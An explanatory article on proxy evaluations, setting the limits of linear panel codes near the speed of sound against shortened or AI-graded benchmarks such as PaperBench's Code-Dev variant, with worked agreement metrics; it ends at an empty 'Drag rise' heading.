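# Cheap Proxy Evaluations and Where They Fail, in Aerodynamics and in AI

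## What a proxy evaluation is and how its agreement is measured

A proxy evaluation is a cheap test or calculation that stands in for an expensive one, called the reference evaluation. Aircraft designers use proxies when they compute the drag of many candidate wings and test only a few in a wind tunnel. AI developers use them when they test a model on a few hundred questions instead of many thousands, or have a second model grade answers instead of an expert. Proxies let people compare far more candidates. The risk is that a proxy may agree with the reference on the candidates evaluated both ways but disagree on later ones.

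This problem is better documented in aerodynamics than in AI. Panel codes, programs that compute airflow by solving a linear equation, gave designers useful results well below and well above the speed of sound but poor results near it. Engineers could explain why because they knew which terms of the full equations the programs omit. AI evaluation has no such equations, so anyone who shortens or simplifies a test of an AI model has to compare it with the original to find out what the new version leaves out.

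### An aircraft example

Engineers split the force of the air on an aircraft into lift, which acts at right angles to the direction of flight, and drag, which acts directly against it. Drag has several causes. Air has viscosity, or internal friction, so the layer of air next to the aircraft's skin pulls on it. If that layer slows too much, the flow breaks away from the surface. Engineers call this separation, and it reduces lift and increases drag. Producing lift also creates drag, because a lifting wing leaves swirling air behind it. Air that has sped up past the speed of sound often slows down again through a shock wave, a very thin front in which the pressure jumps, which also adds drag. Whether shocks form depends largely on the Mach number, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound.

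A panel code predicts some of this. According to Erickson's *Panel Methods* (1990), an introduction written for NASA, such a code can compute the drag due to lift but not separation, skin-friction drag or transonic shocks. A designer needs a wind tunnel or a Navier-Stokes solver, a program that includes viscosity, to predict these. Although panel codes left out much of the physics, Erickson described them as the workhorses of the time for complete aircraft because no other programs in common use could routinely handle such complicated shapes.

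Fidelity is how much of the relevant physics, or of the relevant task, an evaluation includes. Some engineers use the word to mean accuracy instead, and the glossary of *Review of multi-fidelity models* (2016) defines it as "level of accuracy". Fidelity and accuracy can differ. A panel code has the same fidelity at every speed because it always omits viscosity, but its estimate of the lift of a thin wing at a small angle in slow air can be quite accurate because the missing effects are small there. A regime is a range of conditions in which the same effects dominate, so one approximation holds throughout. Low fidelity does little harm within the right regime, but the proxy becomes unreliable when a design crosses into another, and its output may look ordinary in both.

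Which evaluation counts as the reference depends on the task. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) defines a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy the task requires. For aerodynamic design, the survey ranks Navier-Stokes solvers with averaged turbulence highest, followed by Euler solvers, which omit viscosity, and then potential theory, which includes panel codes. For turbulence itself, it ranks the averaged Navier-Stokes solver lowest, below two methods that compute more of the turbulent motion directly, so the same program can be a reference for a wing designer and a proxy for a turbulence researcher.

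The term "low-order" can refer either to the simplified equation a code solves or to how the code treats its panels. A panel code divides the aircraft's surface into small panels and places sources and doublets on them, elementary flows that add up to the flow around the aircraft. Erickson calls a code lower-order if the strength of these elements is constant across each panel, and higher-order if it varies, say linearly or quadratically. PAN AIR is a higher-order code. Its results depend much less on how the user lays out the panels, but it takes more computation. It still solves the same linear equation as the lower-order codes, so refining its panels will not produce a transonic shock.

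In the wider sense, a low-order model leaves out physics, for example by dropping the nonlinear terms of an equation. Peherstorfer and colleagues list this simplification among the standard ways to build a model that needs less computation. Every panel code, including PAN AIR, is low-order in this sense, which is the one that matters for proxies.

### An AI example

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it comes with its own proxy. It tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and retries. After the agent writes its code, the benchmark's software runs it on a fresh machine, and a second AI model grades the outcome against 8,316 criteria. Each criterion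 checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's.

The team also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and keeps only the criteria about the code itself. As Starace and colleagues point out, nobody can fully judge code without running it. If a grader could, skipping the run would lose nothing, since correct code would run and give the right results. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same type of scaffold. The correlation between o1's results on the two versions was 0.48, which the team calls weak. A straight-line relation accounts for only about 23% of the variation.

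The team also gives the equation for that line: full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05. At the average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, it gives a full score of 24.5%, almost exactly the true average. This match is expected, because a least-squares line always passes through the averages of its own data. A correlation within one model's results also doesn't show whether Code-Dev would rank several models correctly.

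The parts that Code-Dev omits probably matter more for some agents than for others. If an agent can barely write the code, Code-Dev will detect most of its failures. If an agent writes plausible code that crashes, it will get credit on Code-Dev that the full benchmark withholds. The two cases are different regimes, much like slow and transonic flow. The full benchmark is also imperfect, because its grader is a proxy for human experts, who took tens of hours to grade a single paper.

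### What AI evaluations cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 to compare 9 models on 9 benchmarks. That paid for 21,730 rollouts, each of which is one attempt by one agent at one task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), a cost survey by the EvalEval Coalition, gives figures for single evaluations. Running one agent through GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning, costs up to $2,829. PaperBench costs about $9,500, including about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for the AI grader. Its Code-Dev variant costs about $4,200.

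Each of these sums pays for a single run, which can be misleading. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can drop from 60% to 25% when it has to succeed at a task in all eight of eight runs. Hugging Face estimates that repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Later figures are of the same order of magnitude. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs several hundred dollars with a leading model, and one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model in the comparison. Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a cost of $3,013.30 for evaluating that OpenAI model, released in September 2026, on an index of nine tests.

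However, Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This makes it cheaper to test at last year's level, but it helps much less with the newest models, which are usually the ones evaluators want to know about.

Running fewer tasks costs less, though not always in proportion. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $41 to $80, depending on how the researchers chose them. That was 18% to 36% of the roughly $225 it cost to run them all.

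### Four things a proxy may get right

Whether a proxy evaluation is accurate enough depends on the question. Predicting how much fuel an aircraft will burn requires the absolute value of its drag, but choosing between two wingtips requires only the increment, which is the difference in drag between two similar designs under the same evaluation. Increments are often easier to get right because errors common to both designs cancel. For example, a panel code omits skin friction, but if two wings have the same surface area, the missing friction is roughly the same for both, so it mostly cancels.

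A proxy used only for ranking can be even less accurate. It must get the sign of every difference right, but it can get the sizes wrong. Leaderboards are used mainly for ranking, and most choices among candidate designs or training methods also need only a ranking.

The remaining question is which side of a threshold a system falls on. Starace and colleagues suggest PaperBench as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are company policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. Knowing that a new model ranks above the last one doesn't show whether it has crossed a threshold. For that, the proxy has to be accurate near the threshold, or someone has to establish which proxy score corresponds to it. Large errors far from the threshold don't matter unless they put a system on the wrong side of it.

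### Measures of agreement

The usual measure for absolute values is R-squared. Write y for a system's reference score, ŷ for the proxy's prediction of it and ȳ for the average reference score. Then, summing over all systems,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect proxy has an R² of 1. A proxy with an R² of 0 does no better than predicting the average for every system, and one with a negative R² does worse.

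Spearman's rho (ρ) replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau (τ) compares pairs of systems. If the proxy puts C pairs in the same order as the reference and D pairs in the opposite order, then without ties τ = (C − D) / (C + D). *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure called decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the proxy picks the same winner as the reference. Without ties this is C / (C + D), which equals (τ + 1) / 2, so a τ of 0.6 means that the proxy puts 80% of pairs in the right order. A coin toss gives a decision accuracy of 50% and a τ of 0.

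This example uses five invented systems, A to E, with reference scores from 70 down to 30, and three invented proxies. The offset proxy adds 20 points to every score. The compressed proxy halves every difference between systems' scores. The noisy proxy is exact for three systems and slightly wrong for the top two. A system passes if it scores above 58.

| | Reference | Offset proxy | Compressed proxy | Noisy proxy |
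|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| E | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| R² | | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Decision accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Right side of 58 | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For the offset proxy, the squared errors add up to 5 × 20² = 2,000. The squared distances of the reference scores from their average of 50 add up to 1,000, so R² = 1 − 2,000/1,000 = −1. This proxy is useless as a source of values, and two systems that should fail pass under it. Yet it gets every increment and the whole ranking exactly right, and anyone who knew that the error was constant could remove it with one reference run. The noisy proxy has by far the best R² and puts every system on the right side of the threshold, but it ranks the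 wrong system first.

Some papers use "R²" for the square of the ordinary correlation, which ignores any constant offset, so the offset proxy would score 1. Correlation is still useful. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) reviews ways to combine a model that needs little compute with one that needs much more. It stresses the statistical relationship between their outputs, which can be strong even when the low-compute model's values are far off.

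The split between values and rankings also appears in real data. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used subsets of tasks to predict full benchmark results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. On one web-navigation benchmark, R² fell below zero while ρ stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga argues that rankings are sounder to report anyway, because full benchmark scores are already distorted, and shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change the order. The distortions can be large. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench.

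But the argument only holds if the distortion is about the same for every system. A panel code underestimates the drag of a wing with shock waves and makes no such error for a wing without them. If the two wings are otherwise close, the code can rank the one with shock waves higher even though its actual drag is greater.

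## How a panel code computes airflow and what it leaves out

The Navier-Stokes equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a viscous, heat-conducting fluid. They are nonlinear because the unknown quantities multiply one another, so adding two solutions does not give a third. A panel code instead solves the Prandtl-Glauert equation, which is linear. Erickson describes it as the simplest form of the flow equations that still contains compressibility, the effect of Mach number on air density. Deriving it from the Navier-Stokes equations takes three simplifications, each of which removes some physics.

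### From Navier-Stokes to Prandtl-Glauert

The first simplification drops viscosity and heat transfer, which leaves the Euler equations. Real air sticks to the skin of an aircraft, so its speed there is zero relative to the aircraft. Without viscosity, air slides freely along the skin, and the equations can require only that none passes through it. The model therefore leaves out the slowed layer of air next to the surface, and with it skin friction and separation.

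The next step is to assume that the flow is irrotational, which means that no small parcel of air spins as it travels. (A parcel can follow a curved path without spinning, as a cabin on a Ferris wheel does.) The velocity is then the gradient of a single function, the potential Φ, so one unknown replaces three components of velocity. If the air also gains no heat and crosses no strong shock, its density depends only on its speed. In steady flow the potential then satisfies, at every point,

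(1 − m²)Φss + Φnn + Φtt = 0.

Here m is the Mach number at that point, s is the direction the air is moving there, and n and t are the two directions at right angles to it. A double subscript means a second derivative in that direction. This is the full-potential equation. It is still nonlinear, because m and s depend on the velocity and therefore on Φ.

The last step removes the nonlinear terms. Write the velocity as the oncoming stream plus a small disturbance with its own potential φ, and discard every term in which disturbances multiply each other. The local flow direction then becomes the direction of the oncoming stream, x, and the local Mach number becomes the Mach number of the aircraft, M:

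(1 − M²)φxx + φyy + φzz = 0.

This is the Prandtl-Glauert equation, in which a single number, 1 − M², represents the effect of compressibility everywhere in the flow. The number is 0.91 at Mach 0.3 and 0.36 at Mach 0.8. As long as it is positive, stretching the x-axis by a factor of 1/√(1 − M²) turns the equation into Laplace's equation, which describes incompressible flow. A code can therefore compute incompressible flow around a stretched aircraft and convert the answer back.

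Above Mach 1 the number is negative, which changes how disturbances spread. In subsonic flow a disturbance affects the air everywhere, although the effect usually fades quickly with distance. In supersonic flow it affects only the air inside a cone that opens downstream, with a half-angle of 30° at Mach 2. Close to Mach 1 the number is nearly zero and the discarded terms are no longer small compared with it, so panel codes fail there.

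### Building a flow out of panels

Because the equation is linear, any sum of solutions is also a solution, and a panel code adds up many copies of two simple ones. A source is a point from which air flows outward, or into which it flows if the strength is negative. A doublet is a source and an equally strong sink pushed together. The potential of a source of unit strength is −1/R, where

R = √(x² + (1 − M²)(y² + z²))

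and x, y and z are the distances from the source in each direction. In incompressible flow R is just the ordinary distance. The potential of a doublet dies off faster, at least as the inverse square of the distance. Sources alone can represent a body's thickness but not its lift. Lift needs faster air above the wing than below it, and doublets can produce that difference.

The user covers the aircraft with N panels, usually four-sided. The code spreads sources, doublets or both over each panel in a fixed pattern, so only their strength is unknown. In the simplest case, each panel j has one unknown strength, λj.

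Next the code works out how much each panel affects every other. Each panel has a control point, typically at its centre. The influence coefficient aij is the component, perpendicular to panel i, of the velocity that panel j causes at panel i's control point when panel j has unit strength. The code finds it by integrating the source or doublet formula over panel j. The derivation of these integrals for PAN AIR fills about 200 pages of the theory manual.

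Air must not pass through the surface, so at each control point the panels together have to cancel the part of the oncoming stream that points through the panel. If V is the velocity of the stream and ni is a vector of length one pointing straight out of panel i, the condition is

ai1λ1 + ai2λ2 + … + aiNλN = −V·ni.

N control points give N linear equations for N unknown strengths, which a computer can solve by standard methods.

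A crude example with invented coefficients has only two source panels, the front and back of a box in a stream of speed 1. Suppose that a panel of unit strength causes an outward velocity of 0.5 at its own control point and 0.1 at the other one. The stream blows into the front panel and out through the back panel, so the equations are

0.5λ1 + 0.1λ2 = 1
0.1λ1 + 0.5λ2 = −1.

The solution is λ1 = 2.5 and λ2 = −2.5. The front panel blows out enough air to stop the stream at its control point, and the back panel sucks in the same amount. The equations require zero flow through the surface only at the control points. Erickson notes that constant-strength panels "leak rather badly" away from those points, so engineers usually interpolate between them to get speeds elsewhere on the surface.

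A panel with both a source and a doublet has two unknowns and needs a second condition. Codes usually apply this condition inside the aircraft, where the equations also produce a flow, although no such flow exists in a real wing. Many codes require the disturbance there to be zero. They can then set the source strengths in advance, from the angle between each panel and the stream, and solve only for the doublets. This roughly halves the number of unknowns, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy.

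For a wing in subsonic flow there is still more than one solution, and the solutions differ in lift. In real air, viscosity determines which one occurs by making the flow leave a sharp trailing edge smoothly instead of turning around it. A panel code doesn't model viscosity, so it has to impose this smooth departure, called the Kutta condition. It does so by adding panels that trail downstream from the edge to represent the wing's wake, and by allowing the potential to jump across them.

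In most codes, the user specifies the shape and position of the wake. This choice hardly matters for a simple wing and fuselage, but it matters when the wake of one surface passes close to another. Erickson describes PAN AIR calculations for a supersonic fighter design with a canard, a small wing ahead of the main one. Calculations with flat wakes in the plane of the two wings agreed less well with wind-tunnel measurements than those with wakes that followed the stream or rolled up at the edges. The aircraft and the equation were the same each time, so the difference came entirely from the user's assumption about the wake.

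Once the strengths are known, the code can compute the velocity at any point. It uses Bernoulli's equation, in which faster air has lower pressure, to convert velocities on the surface into pressures. It then adds up the pressures over all the panels to get the forces on the aircraft and the moments that tend to rotate it.

### Why only the surface needs a mesh

A panel code divides only the aircraft's skin and wakes into pieces, whereas most other flow programs divide the surrounding air into cells. It can do this because of Green's third theorem, under which the potential at any point equals the effect of sources and doublets on the surface plus an integral over the surrounding air. The integrand contains the left-hand side of the Prandtl-Glauert equation, so wherever the equation holds, the integrand is zero and the integral vanishes. If the nonlinear terms are kept, the integral does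 not vanish, and the program needs points throughout the region where those terms matter.

Erickson's example of an F-16A fighter illustrates the difference. TRANAIR, a program that solves the full-potential equation but takes panels as input, used about 3,500 panels for half of the aircraft and also needed a box of 129 × 33 × 33 grid points around them, or about 140,000 in total.

A panel code reduces computation somewhat less than it reduces the number of unknowns, because in subsonic flow every panel can affect every other. With one unknown per panel, 3,500 panels produce about 12 million influence coefficients, and doubling the number of panels quadruples that. But the coefficients depend only on the aircraft's shape, its wakes and the Mach number. The direction of the stream appears on the right-hand side of the equations, so if the wakes stay where they are, an engineer can change the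 angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and reuse most of the work.

Panels also saved people's time. In 1990 most nonlinear programs needed a grid that filled the space around the aircraft and fitted its surface exactly. Erickson identified the difficulty of making such grids as the major technical obstacle to routine transonic calculations for real aircraft. Laying panels on a surface was comparatively easy, even when the aircraft had engines and deflected flaps.

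The idea was practical on very early computers. Raj's Virginia Tech lecture series, *Reflections on the Effectiveness of Applied Computational Aerodynamics for Aircraft Design*, traces it to A.M.O. Smith and J. Pierce at Douglas Aircraft, who began serious work in 1953. In 1954 they computed the flow around simple round bodies described by 24 points, and by the end of 1955 they had reached 150 points. In 1968, Rubbert and Saaris at Boeing published a method for arbitrary three-dimensional shapes and tested it on a wing with a lifting fan inside.

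### What the codes predict

The three simplifications largely determine what a panel code can compute. Wave drag in this table is the drag that comes from shock waves.

| Effect | Predicted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drag due to lift | Yes | Wake panels represent the swirling air that a lifting wing leaves behind |
| Wave drag in supersonic flow | Yes, for slender shapes | The equation has solutions that approximate weak shocks |
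| Skin friction | No | The equation contains no viscosity |
| Separation | No | The equation contains no viscosity |
| Shocks in transonic flow | No | They depend on the nonlinear terms |

A linear code can predict wave drag, which Erickson illustrates with a thin wedge in supersonic flow. A weak shock forms at the front edge at almost the same angle as the cone that bounds any small disturbance, and the air behind it is still supersonic. The Prandtl-Glauert equation describes the limiting case, in which the two angles are equal. PAN AIR's pressures on the wedge came very close to those of a nonlinear theory.

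Thin-airfoil theory, an older method, was less accurate than PAN AIR on the same wedge, although both start from the same equation. PAN AIR imposed the no-flow condition on the wedge's actual faces, whereas the older theory imposed it along a straight line. The simplified geometry evidently caused more error than the simplified equation, and refining the equation would not have fixed that error. An evaluation can lose accuracy through the conditions it sets up as well as through the physics it omits.

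The agreement does not extend to thick bodies or very high speeds. Erickson also compares panel-code pressures on cones with an exact solution of the Euler equations at Mach numbers from 1 to 4, and the errors grow with Mach number. On fighter noses that are not slender enough, one common form of the no-flow condition can even give pressures just ahead of the canopy that are lower than the pressure of the undisturbed air.

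Users can detect some violations of the equation's assumptions with little extra computation. Two standard formulas convert velocities into pressures, and they agree closely only when the disturbances are small. Erickson advises computing both every time, because a substantial disagreement is a sure sign that the flow violates those assumptions. For the fighter with the canard, at Mach 2.2, the two formulas gave noticeably different rates at which lift rises with the angle of attack. The check cannot detect errors from ignoring friction or separation, since both formulas use the same frictionless velocities.

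Engineers can put back some of what is missing. They commonly feed the pressures from a panel code into a separate program for the boundary layer, the layer of air that friction slows down. That program computes how far the layer pushes the outer flow away from the wing. The engineer then thickens the wing by that amount, or models a small outflow of air from its panels to get the same effect, and runs the panel code again. The main result is usually lower lift, because the boundary layer makes the wing act as if it had less curvature. Other codes add wake panels that trail from the sharp leading edge of a highly swept wing, and adjust the shape of these panels until no air crosses them. These codes can represent separation there because the user specifies where it starts.

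Raj limits linear methods to flows that stay attached to the surface and are entirely subsonic or entirely supersonic, based on comparisons with experiments. Within those limits, Raj calls panel codes and their close relatives "today's workhorse" for the early stages of design. Raj also warns that including more physics does not always give more trustworthy results. For example, Navier-Stokes solvers with averaged turbulence do not necessarily produce credible data for flows dominated by vortices and separation.

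### How Boeing used them

*Thirty Years of Development and Application of CFD at Boeing Commercial Airplanes* (Johnson, Tinoco and Yu, 2003) covers the period from the early 1970s, when the company's aerodynamicists still relied almost entirely on approximate formulas, wind tunnels and flight tests. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the general name for computing flows numerically. The panel codes in this history include TA230 and the later PAN AIR, which Boeing calls A502.

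One early application was the 747 that carried the Space Shuttle on its back. The two aircraft were so close that each changed the airflow around the other, and studying them separately would have missed this effect. A panel code could model the pair simply by using more panels.

Another was a set of winglets, small upright fins at the wingtips, for the KC-135, a US Air Force tanker. Johnson and colleagues report a drag reduction of 7 to 8% in the wind tunnel. *Design and Analysis of Winglets for Military Aircraft* (Ishimitsu and Zanton, 1977), which describes the original Boeing study in detail, gives 7.2% for the high-speed tests. NASA's photo caption *KC-135A in flight* (2009) dates the research flights to 1979 and 1980. Those flights confirmed a reduction of about 7% at cruise. These results are good evidence that the winglets worked, but weaker evidence about the code, because they are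 all measurements and not the code's predictions.

In the 1980s Boeing applied PAN AIR to the 737-300 airliner, whose take-off performance was worse than the company had expected. According to Johnson and colleagues, this took 18 analyses of the full configuration. Take-off is difficult for a panel code because the flaps are down and each flap, slat and wing section sheds its own wake, and Boeing's engineers had to assume where each wake went.

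The engineers also used PAN AIR for only part of the answer, the drag due to lift, as Erickson explains. They calculated the wing's friction and pressure losses with a two-dimensional panel code combined with a model of viscosity, and took those of everything else from handbook data. They then compared the ratio of lift to total drag with flight data. The comparison therefore tests the whole combination, and errors in one part could offset errors in another.

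According to the Boeing history, one engineer used A502 to compute 2,400 stability and control characteristics in two days. These are quantities such as how strongly an aircraft turns its nose back into the wind after a gust. No wind tunnel could supply so many so quickly. This speed explains why engineers kept using the code after more complete ones were available, but it doesn't show how accurate the values were.

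### Why differences can be right when totals are wrong

Errors that two similar designs share cancel in the increment between them. To see what is left, let D be the true drag of a design, P the part that the code computes and E everything it leaves out or gets wrong, so that D = P + E. For two designs,

D₂ − D₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (E₂ − E₁).

If the totals for two designs have errors E₁ and E₂, the error in the increment between them is E₂ − E₁, so any error the designs share cancels.

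In the KC-135 study, Ishimitsu and Zanton computed the effect of the winglets at low speed and compared it with wind-tunnel results. TA230, which they call TEA 230, gave the distribution of lift along the wing. Two other methods calculated drag due to lift from such distributions. One analysed the wake far behind the aircraft, and the other was a vortex-lattice program, a linear method that treats the wing as a thin sheet.

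The winglets were meant to lean outward by 20°, but an error in the design and manufacture of the wind-tunnel model reduced this to 6°. The engineers used 6° in the calculation too, so that the comparison would not mix the method's error with the effect of a different winglet angle.

| Condition | Computed drag reduction | Measured drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off, flaps at 30° | 4.7% | 4.1% |
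| Approach, flaps at 50° | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The computed reduction at take-off was 72 drag counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. If 72 counts are 4.7% of the total drag, the total was about 1,530 counts, and the difference between the computed 4.7% and the measured 4.1% was about 9 counts. So E₂ − E₁ was less than 1% of the aircraft's drag, even though the linear programs leave out all of the friction. However, 9 counts is about 15% of the measured reduction. Cancellation makes the error small compared with the total drag, but a designer who wants to know how much fuel the winglets will save needs it to be small compared with the reduction.

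Separation probably accounts for much of the gap. At take-off, air flows around the wingtip at a steep angle to the winglet and produces a sharp suction peak at the winglet's front edge. As lift increased further, the measured benefit tapered off but the computed benefit did not. Ishimitsu and Zanton attribute this to separation beginning on the winglet. The basic aircraft has no winglet, so this error affects only one of the two designs and cannot cancel when they are compared. With the flaps at 50°, the wing needs a lower angle of attack for the same lift. There was little separation on the winglet in the usual range, and theory and experiment agreed well. At still higher lift, the calculation again predicted a large gain, partly because the wing could fly at a lower angle, but wind-tunnel tests did not confirm it.

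The authors concluded that neither method accurately predicted the size of the drag due to lift at the take-off setting, but that both predicted the trends well. At this stage, Boeing mainly needed the trend to judge whether winglets designed for cruise would hurt the aircraft at low speed. The calculation also showed that the winglets increased the structural load. The calculated bending moment on the wing rose by about 3% at the root and by 17 to 19% at 60% of the way to the tip.

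How far designers can trust an increment therefore depends on what they change. Moving an engine or adding a fin to a wing in attached flow mostly alters effects that the code includes. The increment is much less trustworthy when they reshape the upper surface of a wing for cruise near the speed of sound, because the change may strengthen or weaken a shock that the code omits.

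## Why panel codes fail near the speed of sound

Air speeds up over the top of a wing and slows down near the leading edge, so the local Mach number varies. The Prandtl-Glauert equation uses the aircraft's Mach number everywhere. This simplification causes little error at low speed, but close to Mach 1 it leaves out the variation that produces shock waves.

### The missing term

The transonic small-disturbance equation keeps one of the nonlinear terms that linear theory drops:

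(1 − M² − (γ + 1)M²φx/V)φxx + φyy + φzz = 0.

Here φx is the extra speed of the air in the direction of the stream, V is the speed of the stream, and γ is a property of the gas, 1.4 for air. Deleting the term with φx/V gives the Prandtl-Glauert equation. The other nonlinear terms can be ignored because they are small compared with the terms they modify. But the φx/V term modifies 1 − M², which shrinks to zero at Mach 1, so near that speed the φx/V term is not small by comparison.

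Suppose the air at some point moves 5% faster than the stream. At Mach 0.5, the nonlinear term reduces the coefficient of φxx from 0.75 to 0.72, which hardly matters. At Mach 0.8, it reduces the coefficient from 0.36 to 0.28. At Mach 0.95, the coefficient falls from 0.10 to −0.01 and so becomes negative.

The sign of that coefficient determines the equation's type at that point. Where it is positive, the local flow is subsonic and the equation is elliptic. Where it is negative, the flow is supersonic and the equation is hyperbolic, so disturbances spread only downstream. Erickson compares the x-direction in a hyperbolic flow to time in the wave equation.

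In transonic flow, the air around a wing is subsonic in some places and supersonic in others. Air accelerates over the upper surface into a supersonic pocket and has to return to subsonic speed further back. Pressure changes behind the pocket cannot travel upstream through it, so the air inside doesn't start to slow down early, as it would in subsonic flow. Instead, it usually slows abruptly through a shock at the back of the pocket.

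The Prandtl-Glauert equation stays elliptic whenever the aircraft flies below Mach 1, because its coefficient is then positive everywhere, however fast the air moves locally. Its solutions are smooth except on the aircraft's surface and wakes, so they cannot contain a shock in the surrounding air.

Restoring the nonlinear term that panel codes omit is enough to produce shocks. In 1970 Murman and Cole numerically solved the transonic small-disturbance equation, which includes this term. Raj quotes their finding that the supersonic zone and shock waves "appear naturally in the course of the solution". Their equation still leaves out viscosity and rotation, so neither omission explains why panel codes miss shocks.

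### The Prandtl-Glauert correction

For a two-dimensional wing section, which is in effect a slice of an endlessly long wing, linear theory reduces the effect of Mach number to one formula. Engineers describe the pressure at a point by the pressure coefficient Cp. This is the local pressure minus the pressure of the undisturbed air, divided by ½ρV², where ρ is the density of the undisturbed air. A negative Cp means suction. If Cp0 is the value in incompressible flow, the value at Mach number M is

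Cp = Cp0 / √(1 − M²).

The factor 1/√(1 − M²) is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 1.67 at Mach 0.8 and 3.20 at Mach 0.95, and it grows without limit as M approaches 1. It multiplies every pressure on the section, and therefore the lift, by the same number. A graph of pressure along the section gets taller but keeps its shape, so the correction cannot turn a smooth curve into one with the sudden jump of a shock.

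The NACA 0012 is a good test of the formula because many laboratories have measured it. It is a symmetrical section whose thickness is 12% of its chord, the distance from its front edge to its back edge. Sankar's lecture notes, *Prandtl-Glauert Rule for 2-D Subsonic Flow*, compare the formula with measured pressures on this section at zero angle of attack. The agreement is good at lower speeds, deteriorates as speed increases, and is poor once shocks form.

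Vidal, Catlin and Chudyk (1973), in *Two-Dimensional Subsonic Experiments with an NACA 0012 Airfoil*, measured the lift on a model with a six-inch chord at Mach numbers from 0.4 to 0.95. Near zero angle of attack, the lift slope (the rate at which lift rises with angle of attack) increased roughly as the correction predicts up to Mach 0.8. The match was best at Mach 0.4, where the measured slope divided by the correction factor was about 1.7% below the value from incompressible theory.

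Above Mach 0.8 a strong shock formed and the section lost much of its lift at small angles. Between Mach 0.85 and 0.925 the lift slope was very small, although the correction predicts 1.9 to 2.6 times the low-speed value. In earlier tests by Goethert, which Vidal and colleagues cite, the slope at Mach 0.85 was slightly below its incompressible value. The experiments differ on how much lift was lost, but in both, lift fell where linear theory predicts a rise.

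### Where a NACA 0012 reaches the speed of sound

The critical Mach number is the flight Mach number at which the air first reaches the speed of sound somewhere on the section. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Critical Mach Number*, an engineer can estimate it from an incompressible panel solution. The method needs two formulas. One is the Prandtl-Glauert correction, applied to the point with the strongest suction. The other gives the critical pressure coefficient, the value of Cp at which air is moving at exactly the speed of sound:

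Cp,cr = (2/γM²) × {[(2 + (γ − 1)M²)/(γ + 1)]^(γ/(γ−1)) − 1}.

This second formula comes from conservation of energy in air that has not passed through a shock, and it does not assume small disturbances.

The lowest pressure coefficient on a NACA 0012 at zero lift in incompressible flow is about Cp0 = −0.41. As the Mach number rises, the corrected value becomes more negative and the critical value moves towards zero.

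| Flight Mach number | Correction factor | Corrected peak Cp | Critical Cp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.15 | −0.47 | −2.13 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | −0.57 | −0.78 |
| 0.74 | 1.49 | −0.61 | −0.63 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | −1.31 | −0.09 |

The two values meet at about Mach 0.744. The result doesn't depend much on the starting value. Sankar works a similar example with a peak of −0.43 and also gets 0.74. A more accurate correction, the Kármán-Tsien rule, gives 0.73 for a peak of −0.41.

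Above this Mach number, the code's output contradicts the equation's assumption that the whole flow is subsonic. At Mach 0.8 the corrected peak corresponds to a local Mach number of about 1.12. At Mach 0.95 the local Mach number would be about 2.2, and by Mach 0.97 the formula gives a negative absolute pressure. The pressures at Mach 0.8 are smooth and of a plausible size, so the user has to compare them with the critical value to detect the error. This comparison takes almost no computation.

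A fixed speed limit is a poor substitute for this comparison. Course slides from TU Delft give the correction's range as Mach 0 to 0.7, but they also show a section on which the air reaches the speed of sound at a flight Mach number of 0.6. Teaching material from Embry-Riddle (2025) gives example incompressible peaks of −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 for a thin, a medium and a thick section. Solving the two formulas for these peaks gives critical Mach numbers of about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.54. More lift also tends to lower the critical Mach number, because it usually increases the suction on the upper surface.

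The estimate is less reliable for swept wings, which most jet airliners have, because it also requires a rule for how sweep changes the conditions at which the flow becomes critical. *Critical Mach Number Prediction on Swept Wings* (Kirkman and Takahashi, 2017) describes earlier work by the same group that found the published prediction methods inadequate and the equations for the critical pressure coefficient inconsistent with one another.

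Some results remain accurate above the critical Mach number. Vidal and colleagues measured lift slopes that agreed with linear theory up to Mach 0.8, above the estimated critical value of 0.74. A small supersonic pocket with a weak shock changes the total lift only slightly.

### Drag rise

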